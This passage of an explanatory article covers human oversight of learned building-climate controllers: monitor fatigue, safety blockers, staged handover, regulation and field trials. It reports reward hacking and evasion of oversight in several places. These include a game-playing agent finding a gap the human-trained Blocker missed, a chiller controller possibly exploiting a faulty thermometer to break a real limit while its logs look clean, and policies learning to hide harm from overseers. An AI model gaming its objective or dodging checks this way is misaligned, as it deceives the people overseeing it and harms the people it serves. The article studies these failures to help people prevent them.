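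The 2.4 hours are also split into 288 pieces spread over day and night. Staffing the screen for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, who would probably cost most buildings more than the policy saves.

If operators review commands only during office hours, the system needs a rule for the commands nobody reviews. If it carries them out, the policy runs without review for three-quarters of the week. If it blocks them, the old control rules run the plant for that time, and a 9% energy saving shrinks to about 2%.

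Even a tireless reviewer would raise many false objections. Suppose a controller issues about 2,000 commands a week and one in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches both harmful commands but also rejects 1% of the good ones will wrongly reject about 20 a week, so only one rejection in eleven is correct. After a few weeks, the reviewer has good reason to stop objecting.

Having operators check a controller's decisions can also make control worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance lowered a system's performance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Operator approval of the controller's actions suits a short trial period better than permanent operation. Google's data-centre controller recommended actions to operators before it took direct control.

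### Watching a plant that nearly always works

Supervision with an override takes less work, since the operator acts only when something looks wrong, but it requires sustained attention. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about process plants and flight decks, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

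In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that people check automation too little, a failure called complacency, when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. A building operator who also answers the phone and arranges repairs works in those conditions.

Bainbridge observes that automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. In the R = 5 room at 20 °C, with 0 °C outside, the heater runs at 4.0 kW. If a vent gradually jams open, the controller raises the power and the thermometer still reads 20 °C. With a 10 kW heater, the temperature starts to fall only once heat loss exceeds two and a half times its normal value. An operator who also watched the heater power would notice the fault much earlier.

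Taking over also requires time and skill. Bainbridge reports that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. With the chiller off, the earlier server room warms by 1 °C every five minutes, so it rises from 22 °C to the 27 °C limit in 25 minutes. An operator called to the screen might still be working out what was wrong by then. A room like that needs an automatic switch to the fallback controller, whereas an office that cools by 1 °C an hour leaves an operator time to diagnose the problem.

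Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have lost the skill to run the plant manually. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She adds that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. In a building, the owner could run the plant on its old rules for one day a month, with the operators adjusting it. That would reduce a 9% saving to 8.7%, but it would also test the fallback controller and provide fresh data for comparison.

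Bainbridge wrote before learned controllers existed, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review based on case studies in three fields, concludes that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing these problems. Most failures in buildings take hours, which gives operators more time to respond than pilots have but makes it harder to stay attentive.

### Reading the logs

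A controller that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week. Approving each one individually takes 16.8 hours at 30 seconds apiece, while an operator can review the week in perhaps twenty minutes by looking at twenty graphs of the setpoints and a few other measures. The graphs also reveal patterns that are hard to see in single commands. Each command to stop a chiller may look reasonable, but a graph of the week shows that the chiller now starts three times an hour instead of once. A damper that shuts every time a room fills up is just as easy to spot if the graph includes occupancy.

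The disadvantage of periodic review is delay. With a weekly review, a hack that starts at a random moment runs for three and a half days on average before anyone looks. That may be tolerable for wear on a valve, but a frozen coil will have burst by then.

The reviewer also needs to know where each command came from, because the policy, the safety filter, the fallback controller and a person at a thermostat may all change the same setpoint. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber-security agency CISA and eight other agencies, advises owners to log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users. When a safety filter is used, the log should also record the policy's original proposals, because the filter's corrections can hide the policy's bad behaviour.

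A reviewer who reads a log without a question in mind learns little from it. The reviewer can start with the measures that were left out of the reward and look at the hours when each was worst.

### Blocking actions during training

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of human oversight during training, using three Atari games. The researchers defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as the paddle getting close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The learning program received a penalty for each replaced action.

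The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human decisions. It blocked any action whose estimated danger exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions. The Blocker took over from the human, and training continued at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the players learned well without causing any catastrophes, while players trained without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other players, including one they had trained to seek the forbidden zone.

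It worked less well in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. In a known reward hack, the player dies at the right moment to repeat part of that level, where it can earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this hack, but after 16 million frames the player found another by waiting in the top right corner of the screen to be caught. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise that position as dangerous. Deaths became almost as frequent as they were without oversight.

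Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human-labelled frames and retrained the network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The policy had found a gap in the Blocker, but fixing it took little time once somebody had watched the videos.

A comparison player that received the penalties but was never blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the player forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone as it continued to train, so that it had to enter the zone again to relearn this. A building policy that keeps learning while it runs the plant therefore needs its safety filter permanently, however well it has behaved.

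The labour cost follows from a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the player had learned to avoid catastrophes, only one occurred in about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples from that point would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year of watching.

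The Pong figures correspond to about 20,000 observations, which a plant making 288 decisions a day would take 69 days to produce. A simulator would be faster, but sensor readings are harder to read than a game screen. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 166 hours. If the policy seldom misbehaves, the live plant would take 114 years to produce enough observations.

The experiment also covered only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment. An operator could stop a policy from shutting the damper in a full meeting room, because the command is visible and carbon dioxide takes several minutes to build up. But if a room is cold at 9 am because the policy let it cool at midnight, it is too late to step in at 9 am. To catch such failures, a facility manager should judge whole simulated days. Reviewing the five worst days from each of ten saved copies of the policy,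 at five minutes a day, takes about four hours.

To reduce the labour, Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the human only near danger or in unfamiliar situations. They point out that the program that decides when to call must then not miss any new catastrophe. A later paper, *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), describes a related method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv that uses human input to train a detector of unsafe states. When it finds one, the detector hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations, much as a Simplex system hands over to its simple controller.

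*UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, reviews several successors. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how new and how risky the situation is. RLIF gives the policy a negative reward whenever a person steps in. This carries the same risk as penalising a policy for tripping alarms, because the policy may learn only to do harm undetected.

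According to *UniIntervene++*, the operator of such systems must generally still watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its design gives those tasks to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback. This saves labour, but a policy might find situations that the second agent misjudges, as the Road Runner player did with the Blocker.

### Occupants as overseers

The people in a building notice draughts, noise, smells and glare that the sensors don't measure. Thermostat overrides are especially informative because they record when and where someone wanted the room warmer or cooler. They reveal only thermal discomfort, though, and few rooms have a similar control for stale air. Complaints can cover anything, but they tend to arrive late. In the meeting room, carbon dioxide passes 1,000 ppm seven minutes after the damper shuts, and the people there may attribute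 their drowsiness to the meeting rather than the air.

Operators are also less likely to hear about discomfort in rooms with few people. If each uncomfortable person has a 10% chance of complaining on a given day, a cold room with ten people produces at least one complaint on 65% of days, but a cold room with two people does so on only 19%. Sparsely occupied rooms also count for little in an average weighted by occupancy.

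A change in the number of complaints takes months to confirm. If a building had 12 complaints a month under the old rules and has 18 in the policy's first month, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. If those rates continue for four months, the totals are 48 and 72, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. By then the weather has changed too, so the owner should compare the new total with one from the same season under the old rules.

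Putting complaints into the reward turns them into another proxy. Suppose two R = 5 rooms in freezing weather hold ten people and two people, ignoring body heat. Keeping a room at 17 °C instead of 20 °C saves 0.6 kW, or 7.2 kWh over a twelve-hour day. If the reward subtracts 20 points for every day on which someone in a given room complains, the expected penalty is 13 points for the fuller room and 3.8 for the other. The policy that maximizes reward therefore heats the fuller room to 20 °C and leaves the other at 17 °C.

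Penalising overrides creates a similar incentive. If the policy ignores a thermostat, people eventually stop touching it, and the number of overrides falls. Complaints and overrides are more useful to the person who reviews the logs, who can find out what went wrong and add a constraint, such as a minimum temperature for each occupied room.

### Whether review is worth the effort

The argument for human review is that people know things the reward formula leaves out. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers can recognise a broken constraint they would not have thought to list. Their judgement can therefore catch hacks for which no engineer has written an automatic check.

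However, operators can only exercise that judgement if they have the relevant information. On a screen that shows only temperature and energy, a shut damper looks like a saving. Frequent checks also add less than one might expect, because a reviewer who accepts the shut damper at 10.00 will probably accept it again at 10.05. A two-hour meeting spans 24 decisions. If the reviewer had an independent 10% chance of objecting at each one, the chance of catching the shut damper would be 92%, but because the decisions are not independent, the real figure could be close to 10%.

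Bainbridge calls the human monitor's job "an impossible task". If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which ones to accept. For example, no one at a screen can tell within 30 seconds whether a chilled-water setpoint of 7.2 °C is better than 7.4 °C given eleven other settings.

This objection is strong when operators have to judge whether a command is optimal, but to catch reward hacking they have to judge whether the outcome is acceptable. Human judgement is the right standard for that because the true objective is what people want. A day's outcome is also easier to judge than a single command. Having an operator approve commands every five minutes therefore seems to add little to a good safety filter, while an hour a week spent on graphs, complaints and a walk through the building is probably worth the time.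 This conclusion rests on arithmetic and on evidence from other industries, so an owner should test it by planting a few harmless faults, such as a damper left shut in an empty room, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output (wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

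Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the duties of organisations that use these systems, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who is not allowed to switch the policy off would lack the necessary authority. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Warning operators about over-reliance does little if they are doing three other jobs at the same time.

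Most building controllers probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of heating, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued for consultation, leave what McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". Under the draft, heating supply includes district heating and cooling, and the operator must be one that a member state has formally identified as critical. The system must also directly protect people or property from physical harm, which excludes software that only optimises efficiency or cost.

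An ordinary office controller doesn't supply heating to the public and has no critical operator, so it falls outside this category. A district-heating company's controller may fall outside too if it only saves energy. A learned tripwire that triggers a safe stop in the same plant could be high-risk, even though it guards the controller. The draft also treats data-centre services as critical digital infrastructure and lists a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. By the same reasoning, a cooling optimiser would be exempt, but a learned component that protects the servers from overheating might not be. The draft says the assessment should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an independent fallback controller may affect the classification.

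According to the European Commission, a second route into the high-risk class covers safety components of products that need third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. A learned safety cut-out inside a boiler might qualify, depending on which law applies to the boiler.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

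The cyber-security agencies' guidance covers more kinds of equipment, but it is voluntary. It addresses owners of critical infrastructure and uses a definition of operational technology that includes building management systems. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI system does change the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in. This is closer to calling in a person under set conditions than to having one approve every command.

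Under the guidance, operators should also be able to check the system's output with other instruments or their own senses, and large language models should not make safety decisions. The language-model controller that cut the fresh air to 5% on an assumption illustrates the risk. Neither this guidance nor Article 14 is binding for an ordinary office, though, so the owner and the supplier have to agree in their contract who watches the controller and who may switch it off.

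## Putting a controller into a working plant

Once the owner and supplier have agreed who may switch the policy off, the engineer can connect it to the plant. A cautious engineer gives the policy control gradually, with a condition for stopping at each step.

| Step | What the engineer does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Check sensors and equipment | Compares each reading with a second instrument, and each setpoint with what the equipment delivers | Two readings that should match do not |
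| Run in advisory mode | Logs the policy's commands while the old rules run the plant | Commands that nobody can explain |
| Hand over in stages | Lets the policy run the plant for a few hours in mild weather, then widens its range | A trip, or a decline in a measure left out of the reward |
| Compare on alternating days | Switches between the policy and the old rules, and matches weather and load | A saving that disappears when comfort is equal |
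| Review the constraints | Examines every limit that either controller broke or that left no permitted command | A limit whose purpose nobody knows |

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, sets out a similar sequence in which operators train the policy in a simulator, test it on a small physical cooling rig, log its advice in a real data centre, and then connect it in phases. The steps after the simulator were still only planned when the paper appeared. Each deployment below followed only part of this sequence.

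### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google and its subsidiary DeepMind started in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

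*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators asked for the system to control the cooling directly. They had learned some new practices from its recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the 2018 version, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends its choice straight to the plant.

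Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. The software estimates its uncertainty about each action and drops those with low confidence.
2. Two separate layers check every action against safety constraints.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. A monitor watches continuously for broken constraints.
5. If the AI system breaks one, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
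6. The transfer is smooth, so that settings do not jump.
7. The plant's conventional rules stand ready as a backup.
8. A human override is always available and takes precedence over the AI system.

In the two-layer check, the cloud software first compares an action with the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checks the action against its own limits. The local check can stop an action that the cloud software let through because of a software fault or an outdated list, but neither check covers a limit that nobody wrote down.

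The designers also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A narrower range helps against unknown loopholes because it keeps the plant closer to conditions the operators already understand. The system still found strategies that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

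Gamble and Gao report that the improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or maintenance could account for part of it. Their measure, kilowatts per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed), can also improve while power use rises. Suppose a plant's pumps and fans use a constant 50 kW and its chillers use 0.5 kW per ton. At 200 tons, the plant uses 150 kW, or 0.75 kW per ton. At 300 tons, it uses 200 kW, or 0.67 kW per ton, so the ratio is 11% better although the plant uses a third more power. A controller scored on this ratio in an office could improve its score by overcooling the rooms. There is little room for this in a data centre, because the servers determine most of the cooling it needs.

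It is also uncertain whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count this as confirmed without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not just prediction. Luo and colleagues describe the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The distinction matters little for safety, since either kind of controller can exploit a gap in its objective.

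### The controller in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the university's or the commercial building's chiller plant, so their controller learned from plant records. Every day, the software retrained ten neural networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each network used the sensor readings and the 12 values of a proposed action to predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained sensor readings would reach.

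The controller then chose an action in three steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all 59 action constraints.
2. It discarded every candidate predicted to break an observation constraint, after adding a safety margin equal to the spread of the ten predictions.
3. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the spread.

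Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the ten networks predict an average maximum of 7.0 °C. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.3 °C, adding it to the average gives a cautious estimate of 7.3 °C, and the controller discards the action. If the standard deviation is 0.1 °C, the estimate is 7.1 °C and the controller keeps the action. The margin protects against actions on which the networks disagree, but not against an error that all ten learned from the same faulty records.

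The controller explored in 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, by favouring promising actions whose effects were uncertain. These experiments produced useful training data and still had to satisfy both sets of constraints, but an owner should know they are happening in a live building.

A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. A chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, so the 15-minute predictions were too short for that decision.

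Early versions of the networks could predict energy use well from other readings while ignoring some settings, because the old rules had seldom varied them. Ordinary accuracy checks missed this fault, which made the networks useless for choosing those settings. The team therefore wrote unit tests based on engineering knowledge, such as the fact that two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one setting and compares the predicted change in power with the expected one.

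Suppose two chillers use 160 kW at low load and one would use 130 kW. A network that predicts 160 kW in either case matches the records, where two were running, but is wrong by 30 kW when tested on one. The average error on tests of a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To reduce this error, the engineers used only 50 of the 176 available readings as inputs and sometimes accepted worse general accuracy. They also trained only on records from the learned controller's own operation, although operation under the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. Tests like these would also catch a model in which opening a chilled-water valve heats the room, as in the abandoned hotel simulator.

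The old rules ran each plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. The research team and Trane could each switch it off if its recommendations worried them. After a manual shut-off, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

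### Checking the sensors

Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one reading. They recalculated or inferred what they could and dropped the rest from the training data. A checklist from the first site made the work much quicker at the second. Some faults appeared only during operation, when an automatic shut-off led the team to investigate.

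A sensor fault led the controller to learn to set one chiller above the plant's water temperature limit of 45°F (7.2 °C). Each chiller holds its setpoint using a thermometer on the water that leaves it, but a separate master thermometer on the common supply pipe determines whether the plant meets the limit. This chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a master reading of 43°F. Because warmer water generally takes less energy to make, the controller raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F and satisfied the constraint.

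Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered, but do not say which thermometer was wrong. The following table is an analysis of their example, not a result from the trial.

| Possible fault | True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller thermometer reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F |
| Master thermometer reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F |
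| Chiller reads 1°F high and master reads 1°F low | 44°F | 46°F |

If the master was right, the old setpoint made the water colder than necessary and the new one saved energy within the limit. If it was wrong, the old setpoint was exactly right and the new one broke the real limit by 2°F. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the rooms could have become humid while the log recorded no violation, which would be reward hacking. The controller's data are the same in every row, and the ten networks would agree because they all learned from the same two thermometers.

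An engineer can often find the faulty instrument from existing records. The team plotted each chiller's thermometer against the master for times when only that chiller was running. If only one chiller's thermometer differs from the master, that thermometer is probably faulty. If they all differ from it by the same amount, the master is more likely to be faulty. A small difference may be real, because the thermometers are in different places. A calibrated portable thermometer in the common pipe would show which reading is wrong. Until then, a cap of 45°F on the chiller's own setpoint keeps the true temperature within the limit in all three rows.

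Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. If a technician corrects the chiller's thermometer after the controller has learned to add 2°F, a setpoint of 47°F that used to produce water at 45°F will now produce it at 47°F. Daily retraining may be slow to correct this, because each day adds fewer than 300 records to the roughly 10,000 from a month of operation. After any recalibration, the old rules should run the plant until the model has passed its tests again.

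### What advisory mode can find

In advisory mode, the engineer can compare the policy's commands with those of the old rules or another policy under identical conditions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) used advisory mode to check assumptions they had made while developing a controller. The team, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, worked in the laboratory's test building, FLEXLAB. The controller set the temperature and flow of the supply air and the charging rate of a battery.

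Two controllers trained with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices in training, but otherwise identical, requested supply-air temperatures that differed by an average of 4.3 °C. The team had assumed that the seed would hardly matter after enough training. Small errors in the simulated building also mattered, which the team had not expected. Replacing calibrated fan data with uncalibrated data changed the requested temperature by an average of 3.9 °C, even though fan power was typically only 8.5% of the building's load. The team found both problems without sending a command to the equipment.

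A third assumption was that equipment always follows its setpoint, which could only be tested by controlling real equipment. Prakash and colleagues connected the same policy first to the real battery and then to a simulated one that followed every command exactly. Over 24 hours, energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery. One day is too short to make that ratio reliable, but the effect was too large to ignore.

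Advisory mode misses such problems because the plant never carries out the policy's commands. Suppose a policy advises 1 kW of heat for the R = 5 room when it is 0 °C outside, while the old rules supply the 4 kW that holds it at 20 °C. The log shows the same mild-looking disagreement every fifteen minutes, and the room stays comfortable. If the policy were in control, the room would fall to about 15 °C in eight hours. An engineer can catch this case by running the logged advice through a building model, but finding a battery or valve that does not follow its setpoint requires short periods of real control.

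### Handing over in stages

The first stage should test the policy's connection to the plant as well as the policy itself. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in a commercial test building where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms. On the first day, an engineer can disconnect the policy and check that the fallback controller takes over.

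Later stages should widen the range of weather as well as the hours of operation. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learned controller at FLEXLAB between August and October 2023. The room was set up as a 60 m² office, with heated mannequins and a supply of carbon dioxide to simulate people's body heat and breath. During working hours, the controller could set the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% open and the chilled water to 6.7 or 10 °C.

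On mild days, the policy used outdoor air for cooling and kept the chilled water at the warmer setting. It ran on seven such days, and the conventional rules ran on 21. The policy's energy saving, estimated by a regression against outdoor temperature, was 16.8%.

On a hot day, the policy kept the water at 10 °C when the room needed colder water. The room got too warm, and after an hour a separate safety algorithm lowered the setpoint. Guo and colleagues are not certain why the policy failed, but they suggest that training included too little hot weather, that the simulator seldom produced these conditions, or that training had not settled on a good policy.

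Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation, because the policy was scoring badly under its own reward formula. The formula deducted 2.5 points for each degree outside the comfort range in a fifteen-minute step. It also deducted 0.25 points for using 0.25 kWh, and the whole system seldom used more than that in a step. Being 0.1 °C too warm for one step therefore lost as many points as the system could usually have gained by using no energy at all.

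Carbon dioxide readings showed that the air was fresher under the learned controller on mild days. The reward had no term for air quality, but opening the damper saved cooling energy. On a hot day, outdoor air adds to the cooling load, so the policy earns more reward by letting in as little of it as possible. The 20% minimum opening limited the harm. If the handover had covered only mild weather, the policy would have looked good for air quality, even though the incentive reverses in summer. Until somebody has supervised the policy on a hot day, the fallback controller should run the plant whenever the weather is hotter than in the earlier stages.

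*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent deployment in an occupied home. The researchers first compared algorithms in a generic simulated house. They then built a model of the real home, trained several policies on it and installed the best one without further training. It adjusted the heat pump's water temperature and the underfloor heating valves. For part of a heating season, it kept the rooms within their temperature limits. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a manufacturer that is developing the controller commercially, so an independent trial would be valuable.

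### Comparing on alternating days

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules for three months at each site, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. They discarded the first two hours after each switch. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted each comparison by how often those conditions occurred. The savings of 9% and 13% therefore come from a much stronger comparison than Google's 30%.

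Heat stored in a building can distort a comparison like this. Suppose a policy runs the R = 5 room on alternate days and switches the heating off for the last hour of each. The room cools by 1 °C, which saves about 4 kWh out of a daily use of 96 kWh. The old rules then take over and reheat the room in about 40 minutes with the 10 kW heater. If the engineer discards the first two hours of data after the switch, the comparison includes the saving but not the reheating, so the policy appears to save 4% when it has saved almost nothing. There is no evidence that this happened in the Trane trials, where the controller managed water temperatures and predicted only 15 minutes ahead. An engineer can prevent this error by adding any drop in stored heat to the day's energy use and subtracting any rise. Switching once a week would reduce the error to about 0.6%, but would make it harder to compare periods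 with similar weather.

The season also affects the result. Both trials took place as the weather changed between warm and cool, and the saving was larger in cooler weather and at lower loads. On hot days the machines ran near full capacity, which left the controller fewer useful choices. If a policy saves 15% in mild weather and 5% in hot weather, and the plant uses 70% of its annual energy in hot weather, the annual saving is 8%, but a trial with equal energy use in mild and hot weather would show 10%. In one of the trials, the saving also grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software fixes and autumn weather as reasons, but the trial could not separate their effects.

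A fair comparison also has to account for comfort. Mulayim and colleagues ran a learned controller for a month in early 2025 in an occupied house in Indiana, where it chose the thermostat setting for a heat pump with electric backup heating. Adjusted for outdoor temperature, its energy use was 20.9% lower than under ordinary thermostat control in an earlier winter. But the house was also colder, averaging 18.3 °C instead of 19.9 °C.

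They then repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the saving from keeping the house cooler. The learned controller's saving fell to 8.0%. The saving from a conventional planning controller tested in the same house fell less, from 18.1% to 11.3%, so the learned controller went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant in either analysis. Any owner who pays for a percentage saving should ask for both figures.

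### Reviewing the constraints

The 83 constraints in the Trane trials came from long discussions with facility managers, who had never had to write down their knowledge so precisely. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to the old rules. This could happen if one limit required chilled water at 6 °C or below and another, written for a different machine, required at least 7 °C. The team traced each conflict and worked with Trane to correct the limits.

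Some limits were so tight that the old rules broke them too. When the team compared the two controllers' decisions, they also found constraints that kept the learned controller from choosing actions the old rules were taking. The team and Trane relaxed those constraints.

Relaxing a limit because the old controller broke it is reasonable only if somebody knows what the limit protects. The old rules may have been running the plant badly, or they may have broken the limit only when doing so was harmless, for example by shutting a ventilation damper at night. An engineer can find many of these violations before the handover by checking a year of the old controller's records, about 105,000 at five-minute intervals, against the new controller's limits. The check will miss conflicts in conditions that the old rules never produced.

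Complicated limits need tests of their own. One constraint in the trials had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a measured temperature and the other symbols are measurements or values chosen by the facility manager. It looks like a limit that slides with another reading. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the permitted water temperature falls from l₁ = 50°F when it is l₂ = 50°F outside to h₁ = 42°F when it is h₂ = 80°F outside. The formula allows three degrees more than that, up to a maximum of h₃ = 48°F. On an 80°F day, the limit is 45°F.

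If the outdoor sensor reports the same temperature as 27°C, the formula uses 27 as a Fahrenheit value and allows 48°F, the limit for a very cold day. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in their constraints. Calculating each limit by hand for one hot day and one cold day would expose such a mistake.

### Reward hacking in occupied buildings

The Indiana house comes closest to a case of reward hacking in an occupied building. The occupants reported discomfort three times in the month, first on the second day, when the house became cold. The controller also kept the house one or two degrees below the requested temperature in very cold weather, which Mulayim and colleagues attribute to the weight on comfort in its objective.

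The cause was probably different, because a policy that maximised this reward would have kept the house warm. The reward subtracted $3 for each degree-hour away from the requested temperature and $0.15 for each kilowatt-hour. According to the controller's fitted model, keeping the house one degree warmer takes about 1.9 kW of heat. Even with electric backup heating, that costs 28 cents an hour, plus up to about $1.50 a day for higher peak power.

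However, the controller planned with a simpler internal formula, whose weights it gradually adjusted to match the reward. The formula began with almost no weight on temperature and kept a heavy penalty on backup heating all month. The house was therefore probably cold because the controller had not finished learning.

The other two reports do show a gap in the proxy. Both times, the thermostat setting and the room temperature were 18 °C, as the occupants had requested for that time, so the reward recorded no discomfort even though somebody was uncomfortable. Ordinary thermostat control would have aimed for the same temperature, so the requested schedule was at fault and the policy had not exploited the gap.

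Luo and colleagues report no reward hacking at their two sites, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare. If one in five deployed controllers hacked its reward, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing none at two sites. There is even less experience in homes, where Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier tests across four studies.

The evidence is also limited because the Trane trials judged comfort by whether the constraints held, so their results would not show harm that no constraint covered. Developers and manufacturers wrote most of the field reports, and they have little reason to look for such harm. The guards may have prevented some hacking, but no trial ran without them for comparison. If the master thermometer was the faulty one in the 47°F case, then a published energy saving came from reward hacking.
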